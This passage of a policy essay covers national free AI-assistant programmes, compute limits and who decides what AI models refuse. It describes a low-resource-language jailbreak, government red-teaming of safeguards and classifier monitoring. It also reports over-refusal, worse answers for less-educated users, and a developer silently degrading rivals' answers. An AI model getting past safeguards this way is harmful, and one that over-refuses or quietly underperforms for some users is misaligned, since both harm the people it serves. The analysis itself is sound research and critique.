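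Language can leave people out even where a service is available. Mozilla reports that a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has been building its own speech models because there is hardly any commercial market for AI in te reo Māori. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. Neither system would do well on a general benchmark, but farmers can use the cassava model in places where they couldn't connect to a better one in a data centre.

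## Case reports: countries that give everyone an AI assistant

Several governments now give their citizens an AI assistant or are about to. These programmes are the closest thing so far to a trial of universal access, although none offers superhuman advice. They differ a lot in who runs the AI, who pays for it and what happens to the records of people's questions.

### Malta: a course, then a year of ChatGPT

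In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership that would give every Maltese citizen who finished a course on AI a free year of ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month. The offer also covers Maltese citizens abroad and anyone registered with the state's online identity system, according to The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026).

The University of Malta designed the course, which has three parts and is open to residents aged 14 and over. People who pass can choose between ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft 365 Personal, an office suite that includes Microsoft's AI assistant. Requiring some training makes sense, given how much a brief lesson helped law students who used AI. But the requirement excludes anyone who never takes the course, and some of those people may need an advisor most.

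In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished it, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reported, from an answer in parliament, that about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished by early November. Those who finished make up about 6% of Malta's roughly 540,000 people. The number finishing each week had fallen from about 2,300 to about 1,000.

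These figures don't show how many people chose ChatGPT or were still using it a few months later. The first free subscriptions will run out in about May 2027. The number of renewals will then give some idea of how useful people found it, though some who found it very useful won't be able to afford $240 a year.

The Next Web calculated that a year of ChatGPT Plus for every resident would cost about $130 million at the normal price. For the 32,000 people who finished the course, the cost would be at most $7.7 million. Malta probably pays much less, but the price is not public. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the contract because it contained commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to an opposition politician in confidence.

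Because the contract is secret, the Maltese can't tell whether their government negotiated better privacy terms than those of an ordinary Plus account, which let OpenAI train its models on people's conversations unless they opt out. They also can't tell what OpenAI may charge when the year is over. The Next Web thinks OpenAI hopes to turn people who would never have bought a subscription into paying customers. If it succeeds, Malta will have spread the use of AI by making more people dependent on one foreign company.

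### South Korea: domestic models, free and without limits

Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, reports that the South Korean government wants to narrow the gap between people who use AI and people who don't, and to rely less on foreign companies that could raise their prices or end a service. To do this, it plans to offer a free assistant that has no usage limits and runs mainly on Korean models.

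In August the science ministry chose three groups of companies to run competing versions. The groups are led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the country's main messaging app. According to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*, they will share 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors this year, and the state will pay part of their costs from 2027. Naver, Korea's largest online platform, stayed out. It reportedly worried that the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models would leave it with little return on its investment.

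The service had not opened to the public by 2 December 2026, so all the evidence about it so far concerns plans. The companies were making final checks before a launch on 15 December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026).

Some of the plans deal with obstacles that a free subscription wouldn't remove. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's group will let people who struggle with apps use the assistant by telephone or text message. Kakao will put its version inside its messaging app, so users won't have to install or learn anything. It hopes for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027. Besides giving advice, the assistants will make bookings and payments.

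Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, reports that at least half of each service's AI use must go to qualifying Korean models and at least another 30% to models from other Korean companies, leaving at most a fifth for foreign models. One policy expert told Han that this was "essentially an industrial policy". With this quota, no foreign company can shut the service down by withdrawing a model, but users may get worse answers than the same money could have bought abroad.

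Korea will still depend on Nvidia for most of its processors. This dependence is milder, because a supplier can't take back a chip as easily as it can close an account. But if the United States restricted exports, Korea would find it hard to expand the service. Two Korean chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, belong to the groups, and KT plans to use other AI chips alongside Nvidia's.

With three hosts, people can switch if one behaves badly. However, all three groups include companies with something to sell. Kakao's includes a bank, and KT's includes a fashion retailer and a property-listing site. Someone who asks one of these assistants about a loan or a flat could get advice that favours a partner, and the e-book experiment showed that people rarely notice this kind of bias.

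The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the technology was almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). A Korean report by 김 (2026), *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*, says he claimed more than 90%, and adds that the original aim was only to match foreign companies' free versions. Neither report names a test behind the figure.

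Even if the 90% figure is accurate, there could still be a large gap on difficult work. For example, GPT-5.4 mini came close to GPT-5.5 on science questions but fell far behind it on hacking. A Korean asking how to renew a passport wouldn't notice such a gap, but someone preparing a complicated lawsuit might.

### How many people the processors can serve

The amount of computing power also limits the quality of advice. In July, when the government planned to give each operator 256 processors, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) estimated how many people that allocation could serve.

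According to Nvidia, one B200 processor running a medium-sized model with 70 billion parameters can produce about 10,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per second. At that rate, 256 processors can produce 2.56 million tokens per second, or about 221 billion a day if they run continuously.

But people don't spread their questions evenly over the day, and Nam assumes that demand peaks at six times the average. If the processors can only just meet that peak, they run at a sixth of capacity on average and produce about 37 billion tokens a day. Nam also assumes that each person asks four questions a day and gets 500-token answers, or 2,000 tokens in total. The processors could then serve about 18.4 million people a day. The government estimates that 23 million Koreans use generative AI, and most of them already use foreign services, so this could well be enough at first.

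An AI that reasons at length uses far more tokens, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Comparing several legal strategies or checking a long business plan might take 50,000 tokens. If everyone used that many each day, the same processors could serve only about 737,000 people. The table also shows the result for all 512 processors that the three groups will share.

| Tokens per person per day | People served by 256 processors | People served by 512 processors |
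|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.4 million | 36.9 million |
| 10,000 | 3.7 million | 7.4 million |
| 50,000 | 737,000 | 1.5 million |

Giving everyone deep advice takes far more computing power than giving everyone access to an assistant. The South Korean government's 512 processors could give short answers to most of the country's roughly 52 million people. Giving everyone 50,000 tokens a day would take about 18,000 processors, or 35 times as many.

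A small number of heavy users can also take much of the capacity. If 4% of people used 50,000 tokens a day and the rest used 2,000, the average would nearly double, and 256 processors could serve 9.4 million people instead of 18.4 million. Nam warns that free and unlimited access could attract people who now pay for AI and have a lot of work for it. The government also plans to give every citizen a personal agent from 2027, and an agent that carries out long tasks would use more tokens than a chatbot.

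The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts only the text that the AI writes, although reading a long contract takes computing too. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the one in Nvidia's test, so each processor would probably serve fewer people. The drop might be much less than tenfold, though, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The table also leaves out the computing that the companies have to add themselves.

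Better scheduling would also help. Chats need replies within seconds, but long questions, such as those from someone preparing for a hearing next week, can wait until morning. If the processors worked through long questions at night and the peak fell to twice the average, 256 of them could serve 2.2 million people instead of 737,000, at 50,000 tokens per person a day.

Most people also don't need deep advice every day. If everyone used 50,000 tokens one day in every 25 and 2,000 on each of the others, 512 processors could serve about 19 million people. A tenant could save her 50,000-token days for the week of her hearing. This would do more to make disputes fairer than a promise of unlimited use, which favours whoever has the most work to give the AI. The company opposing her could still buy as much extra computing as it wanted.

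### Paying people for their data

At a cabinet meeting on 1 December, Bae said the service's first advantage was that it is free, and President Lee Jae-myung disagreed. Lee said that people undervalue free things and suggested charging a fee and refunding it in local currency, according to 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*. He also suggested giving citizens coupons for the provider of their choice, saying that companies with guaranteed funding would have no reason to work hard. The government still plans to launch the service free while it considers vouchers and payments for data, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026).

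Coupons would give users some power over the companies that host their advisor, because users who stopped trusting a company would spend their coupons elsewhere. Coupons would also give everyone the same amount to spend. But companies would earn more by being popular, and people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them.

Lee's other idea was a "data dividend", a reward for people who share records of how they use AI. Heavier users would get more, since they produce more data for training Korean models. Bae suggested loyalty points as the reward.

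Such a reward would return some of the value of AI to the people whose data helped build it. But people short of money would have the strongest reason to hand over their conversations, while richer people could more easily keep theirs private. A tenant might give up a record of how she planned to fight her landlord in exchange for a few points. Rewarding heavy use could also encourage people to leave agents running just to collect points, which would use up computing that others needed.

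Lee said that Korea's data "should be managed by us, utilised by us" and cited a breach involving Anthropic's Mythos model. Storing data in Korea makes it harder for foreign companies and governments to access, but it doesn't protect users from Korean companies or the Korean state. The science ministry has discussed privacy and security measures with the three groups, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services*. Many users will care more about how long the companies keep conversations, and whether officials can read them, than about which country the data is stored in.

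The assistants will also be closely connected to the state. 김 reports that 27 public bodies will offer 46 AI services through them by the end of 2027, including tax advice, health management and a service to detect children and teenagers in crisis. This could save people many hours of paperwork, but someone who disagrees with the tax office would get advice through a service the tax office helped build.

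### A government chatbot in the United States

America.gov, the American government's chatbot, opened on 29 September 2026 to help people with tasks such as registering to vote or replacing a social security card. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, runs it using xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). It draws its answers from official websites and links to them. Anyone can use it without an account, which makes it easier to ask sensitive questions anonymously.

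On the first day, the US government's chatbot said that official assessments had not found enough fraud to change the result of the 2020 election, which contradicts President Trump. When asked the same question a day later, it said it didn't comment on past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Joe Biden, so if the settings were changed, the change didn't cover everything he disputes.

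The case is better evidence of how quickly a host can change what everyone hears than of political interference. It is weak evidence of interference because a cautious agency might keep any chatbot away from election disputes. As with Grok, people noticed the change because it was conspicuous. Here, politicians had already shared the first answer widely.

America.gov is also much narrower than a general advisor. When Scribner tried one of its suggested questions, about investing for a child, it replied that it couldn't give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some common approaches. It can help people find the right form, and it should be able to handle applications and renewals from 2027, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). But it isn't designed to help people win disputes, especially with the government.

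### A public model and schemes for schools

Switzerland has paid for a model instead of a service. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and methods, so outsiders can run it and study how it was made. A city or hospital could use it without depending on an outside host.

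Switzerland's Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and someone still has to pay for the computing to run it. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the same size as the model in Nam's estimate, so a few hundred processors could give millions of people short answers from it. Switzerland has shown that a small country can build a model that belongs to the public, but keeping that model close to the best private ones would take far more money.

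Other governments have started with particular groups. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, planned to give about 20,000 upper-secondary students AI tools in its first year. OpenAI works with both Estonia and Greece on education, and Anthropic has a project to give teachers in Iceland access to Claude. The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) reports on a Malaysian scheme for people aged 18 to 30. Schools can teach students to question the AI's answers, but a free subscription doesn't include that teaching. These schemes also leave out most adults, including most people fighting an eviction or running a small business.

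The four national projects leave users dependent on different parties:

| Country | Who hosts the AI | Who pays | Whose model | What happens to users' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | OpenAI or Microsoft | Undisclosed for the first year, then the user | American | Secret contract, so any special terms are unknown |
| South Korea (planned) | Three groups of Korean companies | The state and the companies | At least 80% Korean | Users may get rewards for sharing it |
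| United States | A federal agency | The federal government | American, from xAI and Google | No account needed, and a general promise of privacy |
| Switzerland | Anyone who downloads the model | Public funds for building it, the host for running it | Swiss | Depends on the host |

Of these arrangements, Malta's gives people the most capable AI, but a foreign company controls it. Apertus gives them the most independence but the weakest answers. South Korea's falls in between, if it works as planned.

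### Measuring whether power has shifted

Nobody has measured whether any of these programmes changed who gets their way. Malta counts how many people finish a course, and Kakao has set targets for monthly users. Bae said in September that ease of use, frequency of use and usefulness in daily life mattered most. A government could do well on all three while landlords, banks and ministries won as many disputes as before.

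Better measures would include how often citizens win appeals against tax and benefit decisions, how much tenants recover from landlords, and whether small firms gain customers from large ones. Researchers would also need data on computing use by income.

They would also need a comparison group. People who finish a course in Malta are probably more organised than those who don't, so they might win more disputes even without AI. Malaysia could solve this problem cheaply with a lottery. If 200,000 people applied for its 100,000 subscriptions, the government could choose recipients at random and follow both groups for a year. If 2% of each group had a serious dispute and those without a subscription won 40% of theirs, the study would probably detect an improvement of about 4 percentage points.

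South Korea will find this harder because it plans to open its service to everyone at once. It could still introduce the deeper, more expensive advice in some randomly chosen districts first. If tenants there did no better in disputes with their landlords than tenants elsewhere, the government would have a reason to spend the money for its next thousand processors on something else, such as legal aid.

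## Rules, orders and public panels: who decides what the advisor refuses

Even if a country gave everyone the same AI, people would get unequal advice if it answered some of them and refused others. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both versions cost the same, so users need permission, not more money, to get the one with fewer safeguards.

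### How a refusal policy works

A developer usually begins by writing down how its AI should behave. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. The developer then trains the model to follow the document, with imperfect results. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

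Because users can still trick a trained model into giving a harmful answer, developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, released that June, describes the company's screening for hacking. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends suspicious cases to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. In Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model answers blocked requests instead, and the user gets a notice.

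The last step is to check who is asking. Under tiered access, a security firm that passes the check gets a version with some classifiers relaxed. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' conversations for 30 days to look for misuse.

These steps can follow different rules. The biology classifier has written rules separate from Claude's constitution, so a nurse couldn't tell from the constitution which of her questions would go to the weaker model.

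### What an exemption is worth

People exempt from a refusal have a better advisor than everyone else. Anthropic's June tests, in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, give an idea of how much better. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that replaced Fable 5 on such requests, succeeded in 8.8%. Even if Opus answered every request, a member of the public would need about 23 independent attempts to match an exempt user's chance of success in one.

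An exemption may also make up for a lack of rare expertise, letting a general biologist with an exemption compete with a specialist without one. In another exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease, though six teams are too few to settle anything.

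Outside the protected fields, the exemption makes little difference, so a tenant preparing for a hearing would get the same help from either Mythos or Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work. When Fable 5 came out, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch to a weaker model.

A less visible safeguard may matter more for concentrated power. Fable 5 also switched to the weaker model when a request would help someone build a leading AI system, for example by designing the software that trains it. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers who may lack its safeguards. But its own staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, so the company was exempt from a rule that slowed its competitors. The rule may well make AI safer, but it also protects Anthropic's advantage over those competitors,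 and the company is poorly placed to judge whether the added safety justifies that advantage.

### Who gets an exemption

Anthropic chooses the exempt organisations, increasingly together with the US government. Before launching Mythos 5, it announced plans to extend an earlier version to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. After the government made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 in June, the company restored access for a set of American organisations. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version was still available only to American organisations in September, although the company was working with the government to admit foreign ones. Meanwhile, a bank in Nairobi had to defend itself with a weaker AI than an approved bank in New York.

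OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their staff. Admitting individuals matters because volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone relies on. OpenAI (2026) also wants governments to adopt policies that widen trusted access to AI for cyber defence. Google took a narrower approach in 2025, when it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organisations and professionals for research.

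All of these programmes favour people who know they exist and have time to apply. Anthropic has partly avoided this problem with Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest fixes. Customers benefit from the dangerous ability but can't use it against anyone else. This is a promising way to narrow the gap between exempt users and everyone else, at least in software. It's harder to imagine an equivalent for virologists, whose harmless experiments can require the same knowledge as harmful ones.

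### Harmless requests that the advisor refuses

Strict safeguards catch many people who mean no harm, mostly because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million comes from someone planning a biological attack. If a classifier flags 99% of those requests and 1% of the rest, it will flag about 10,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

Anthropic accepted many such mistakes when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all questions about biology because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained about harmless requests setting off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

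Two months later, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology questions that went to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms and laboratory results, but Fable still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules. In September, Anthropic let the public version look for software flaws, but not build attacks that exploit them. This and other changes cut the hacking safeguards' interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool by about 60%.

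These figures show that the original rules blocked far more than they needed to, but not how many harmless requests are still blocked, because a cut of 85% could leave a few mistakes or many. Developers could publish the number of requests they block in each field and let outsiders check a sample.

Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave chatbots ordinary questions with short descriptions of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the user was described as less educated and not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% with no description. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for sensitive information from users who appeared to be young, female or Asian-American.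 It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions the user would probably oppose.

Translating a dangerous request into a less common language can get past a model's refusals. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of dangerous requests in English, but to 79% when they could try several less common languages. A refusal policy that works only in major languages does little to stop a determined attacker but still inconveniences most honest users.

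Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the numbers don't describe current ones. But the problem could persist, because an AI has to guess what a user intends from limited clues. OpenAI's revised Spec has new guidance on using past conversations and stored memories to work out what users want. This could help a model recognise a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses. It could also give the model more material for an unfair guess, and users would rarely find out what had counted against them.

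### Developers as deciders

Developers currently decide most refusals. They know their models best, can see how people misuse them, and can act quickly. Anthropic restricted a model of this class to a few organisations, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also took only two days to stop silently giving rival developers worse answers and start openly switching them to a weaker model.

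OpenAI's Model Spec sets out an order of authority, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer limits, businesses that build products on its models set narrower ones, and users direct the work within both. Users can override some defaults but not the highest rules, which only OpenAI can write. If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should warn her but let her decide. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, approves of much of the document but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

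Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution, which emphasizes character more. A rule is easier for a user to check and to cite in a complaint. A model with good judgement may handle a situation nobody foresaw, such as a new kind of fraud, but its refusals are harder to predict.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It likens this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If this worked, the advisor's refusals would be a check on powerful people. However, Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so the most powerful customers might use a version with weaker limits. Anthropic could also change the rule or train a model without it.

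Developers answer to few people for these choices. Altman says in his statement of principles that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its limits as evidence accumulates, but OpenAI still judges the evidence. Meta's board will check each release against the safety criteria it has approved, and Zuckerberg encourages other companies to adopt something similar. A board can stop a reckless chief executive if its members are willing to defy him, but it is much less likely to object to a refusal that is good for business, such as one that blocks competitors.

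### Governments as deciders

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

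The government acted because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. When the models returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Even at a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

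The episode shows that a government can overrule a developer within days, but also that its intervention can disrupt uses unrelated to the problem. Everyone who used Fable 5 to write software or analyse a budget lost it for 19 days because of a weakness in the hacking safeguards. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

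Governments can have expertise in testing safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's before launch and, within a few hours, found a way to make the model answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. A separate programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses had produced no general-purpose jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The two tests had different goals, but the British result suggests that a specialised public body can find problems that a company's own process misses.

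Accountability is harder to judge. Voters can remove a government, but they need to know what it has decided. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A government that can block a model in secret could use the threat of a block to get an exemption for its own agencies, or to make the public version refuse questions that embarrass the government. There is no evidence that this happened in June, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

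Three proposals in Congress, among them Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would give the government's role a legal basis. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

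These proposals mostly concern whether a company may release a model, rather than which questions the model may refuse. But a company that needs approval has a reason to make its model refuse anything that might worry the regulator. The regulator would be blamed for a disaster but very little for a million harmless questions that went unanswered. A law could correct for this by making the regulator count wrongful refusals as well as risks.

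The largest companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI supports mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models, which would constrain OpenAI itself. It also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, whereas none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A single national standard is simpler to follow, but it leaves companies only one regulator to influence.

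### Asking the public

Both leading American developers have asked ordinary people how AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consulted about 1,000 Americans, who voted online on proposed rules for a chatbot and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements that had broad support across different groups of voters and turned them into a constitution.

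According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang and colleagues, 2024), the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. In a limited experiment, the researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The public's model was about as capable as the other and showed less social bias on a standard test. Anthropic kept its own constitution but added a principle about disability from the exercise when it trained Claude 3.

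OpenAI first paid ten teams $100,000 each to develop methods for public decision-making about AI. Then, for *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. Their views mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. It rejected other changes. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company kept its restriction because it feared mass political targeting.

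OpenAI may have been right about the danger, given how persuasive chatbots can be. But the example shows that these exercises were consultations, in which the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and participants could not appeal. In both exercises, the companies asked mainly how a chatbot should talk about values and controversial subjects, and did not ask participants to decide who should get Mythos.

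Surveys suggest that people don't want to leave these decisions entirely to either companies or the government. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Yet Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, so some people may prefer a regulator they distrust to having none. Neither survey covered what people would accept if the rules made their own advisor less useful.

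A public panel could judge what the advisor should refuse better than a survey could, because its members would have time to hear from experts. They could decide how many patients' questions it is acceptable to block to stop one attacker, and whether a foreign hospital should have the same exemption as an American one. These are questions about values, so members wouldn't need to know which virus experiments are dangerous, and a virologist would have no special authority. But a panel would take months, so someone else would have to deal with emergencies. Whoever chose the members and wrote the briefing could also influence the result.

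### Leaving it to users

Zuckerberg would leave most of these choices to users. In his essay for Meta, he writes that each agent should share its owner's goals and values, within legal and safety limits, and that people's access should be restricted only when "truly required". This approach suits decisions that mainly affect the user. If someone wants a harsh review of her novel or an argument for an unpopular policy, a company has little reason to overrule her, and she knows what she wants better than any regulator does.

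Letting users set their own limits doesn't work for harm to other people, because an attacker would allow himself everything. Zuckerberg's exception for safety covers these cases, but somebody has to define it, and at Meta that would be the company and its board. Most of the serious disputes are about such cases, so users would not get to decide them.

The exception for the law creates a different problem, because a government could ban advice on organising strikes or avoiding surveillance. A law-abiding advisor would then refuse to help the people who most needed a check on their rulers. In a democracy, users can challenge such a law in court or vote to change it. In a dictatorship, a law-abiding advisor would help the ruler stay in control. Developers would have to decide which governments' laws their models should follow, and that would give those companies a lot of power.

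| Who decides | Expertise | Accountability | Speed | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the model and how people misuse it | Weak, mostly through customers, critics and boards | Days to months | Their own commercial interests |
| Governments | Strong in specialised testing bodies | Voters and courts, if decisions are public | Days for an emergency order, much longer for a law | Political leaders and the largest companies |
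| Public panels | Good on values, limited on technical risks | Weak unless a law gives them a formal role | Months | Whoever picks the members and questions |
| Users | Best on their own needs | The law, usually after any harm | Immediate | Hosts and advertisers that influence their choices |

A sensible arrangement would split these decisions. Users could control anything that mainly affects themselves. Specialised testing bodies could judge which abilities are dangerous, and public panels could judge how much inconvenience to accept to guard against them. Developers would still build the safeguards and respond to emergencies, but they would have to explain blocked requests and offer an appeal. They should also publish the number and type of organisations with exemptions in each country, which would take little effort and show what kinds of organisations had a better advisor than the public.

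### Models whose refusals users can remove

None of this applies in the same way to open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. The developer makes one decision for everybody when it publishes the model. In one sense this is fairer than tiered access, because nobody needs permission to get the unrestricted version, but it is also more dangerous for the same reason.

Open models also limit what refusals by other companies can achieve. In 2026 the best open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If Fable refuses to build an attack, an attacker may only have to wait that long for an open model that will build it. The delay can still help in software, since PHP's developers needed only ten weeks to prepare fixes. It would help much less in biology, where defences can take years.

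A government could ban companies from publishing models with dangerous abilities, but an American law wouldn't stop a Chinese company from doing so. Zuckerberg also opposes restrictions on using foreign open models, because he thinks they would give people worse AI and centralise control. His argument is strongest for models that are useful in business and law but add little danger.

Another option is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model kept its general abilities and resisted learning the missing material even when trained on 300 million tokens of it. But it could still use dangerous information included with a question. A superhuman model might also work out the missing facts from the rest of biology, and a state with its own laboratories and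 scientists could add them back. So removing the knowledge would restrain amateurs more than governments, as ordinary refusals do.
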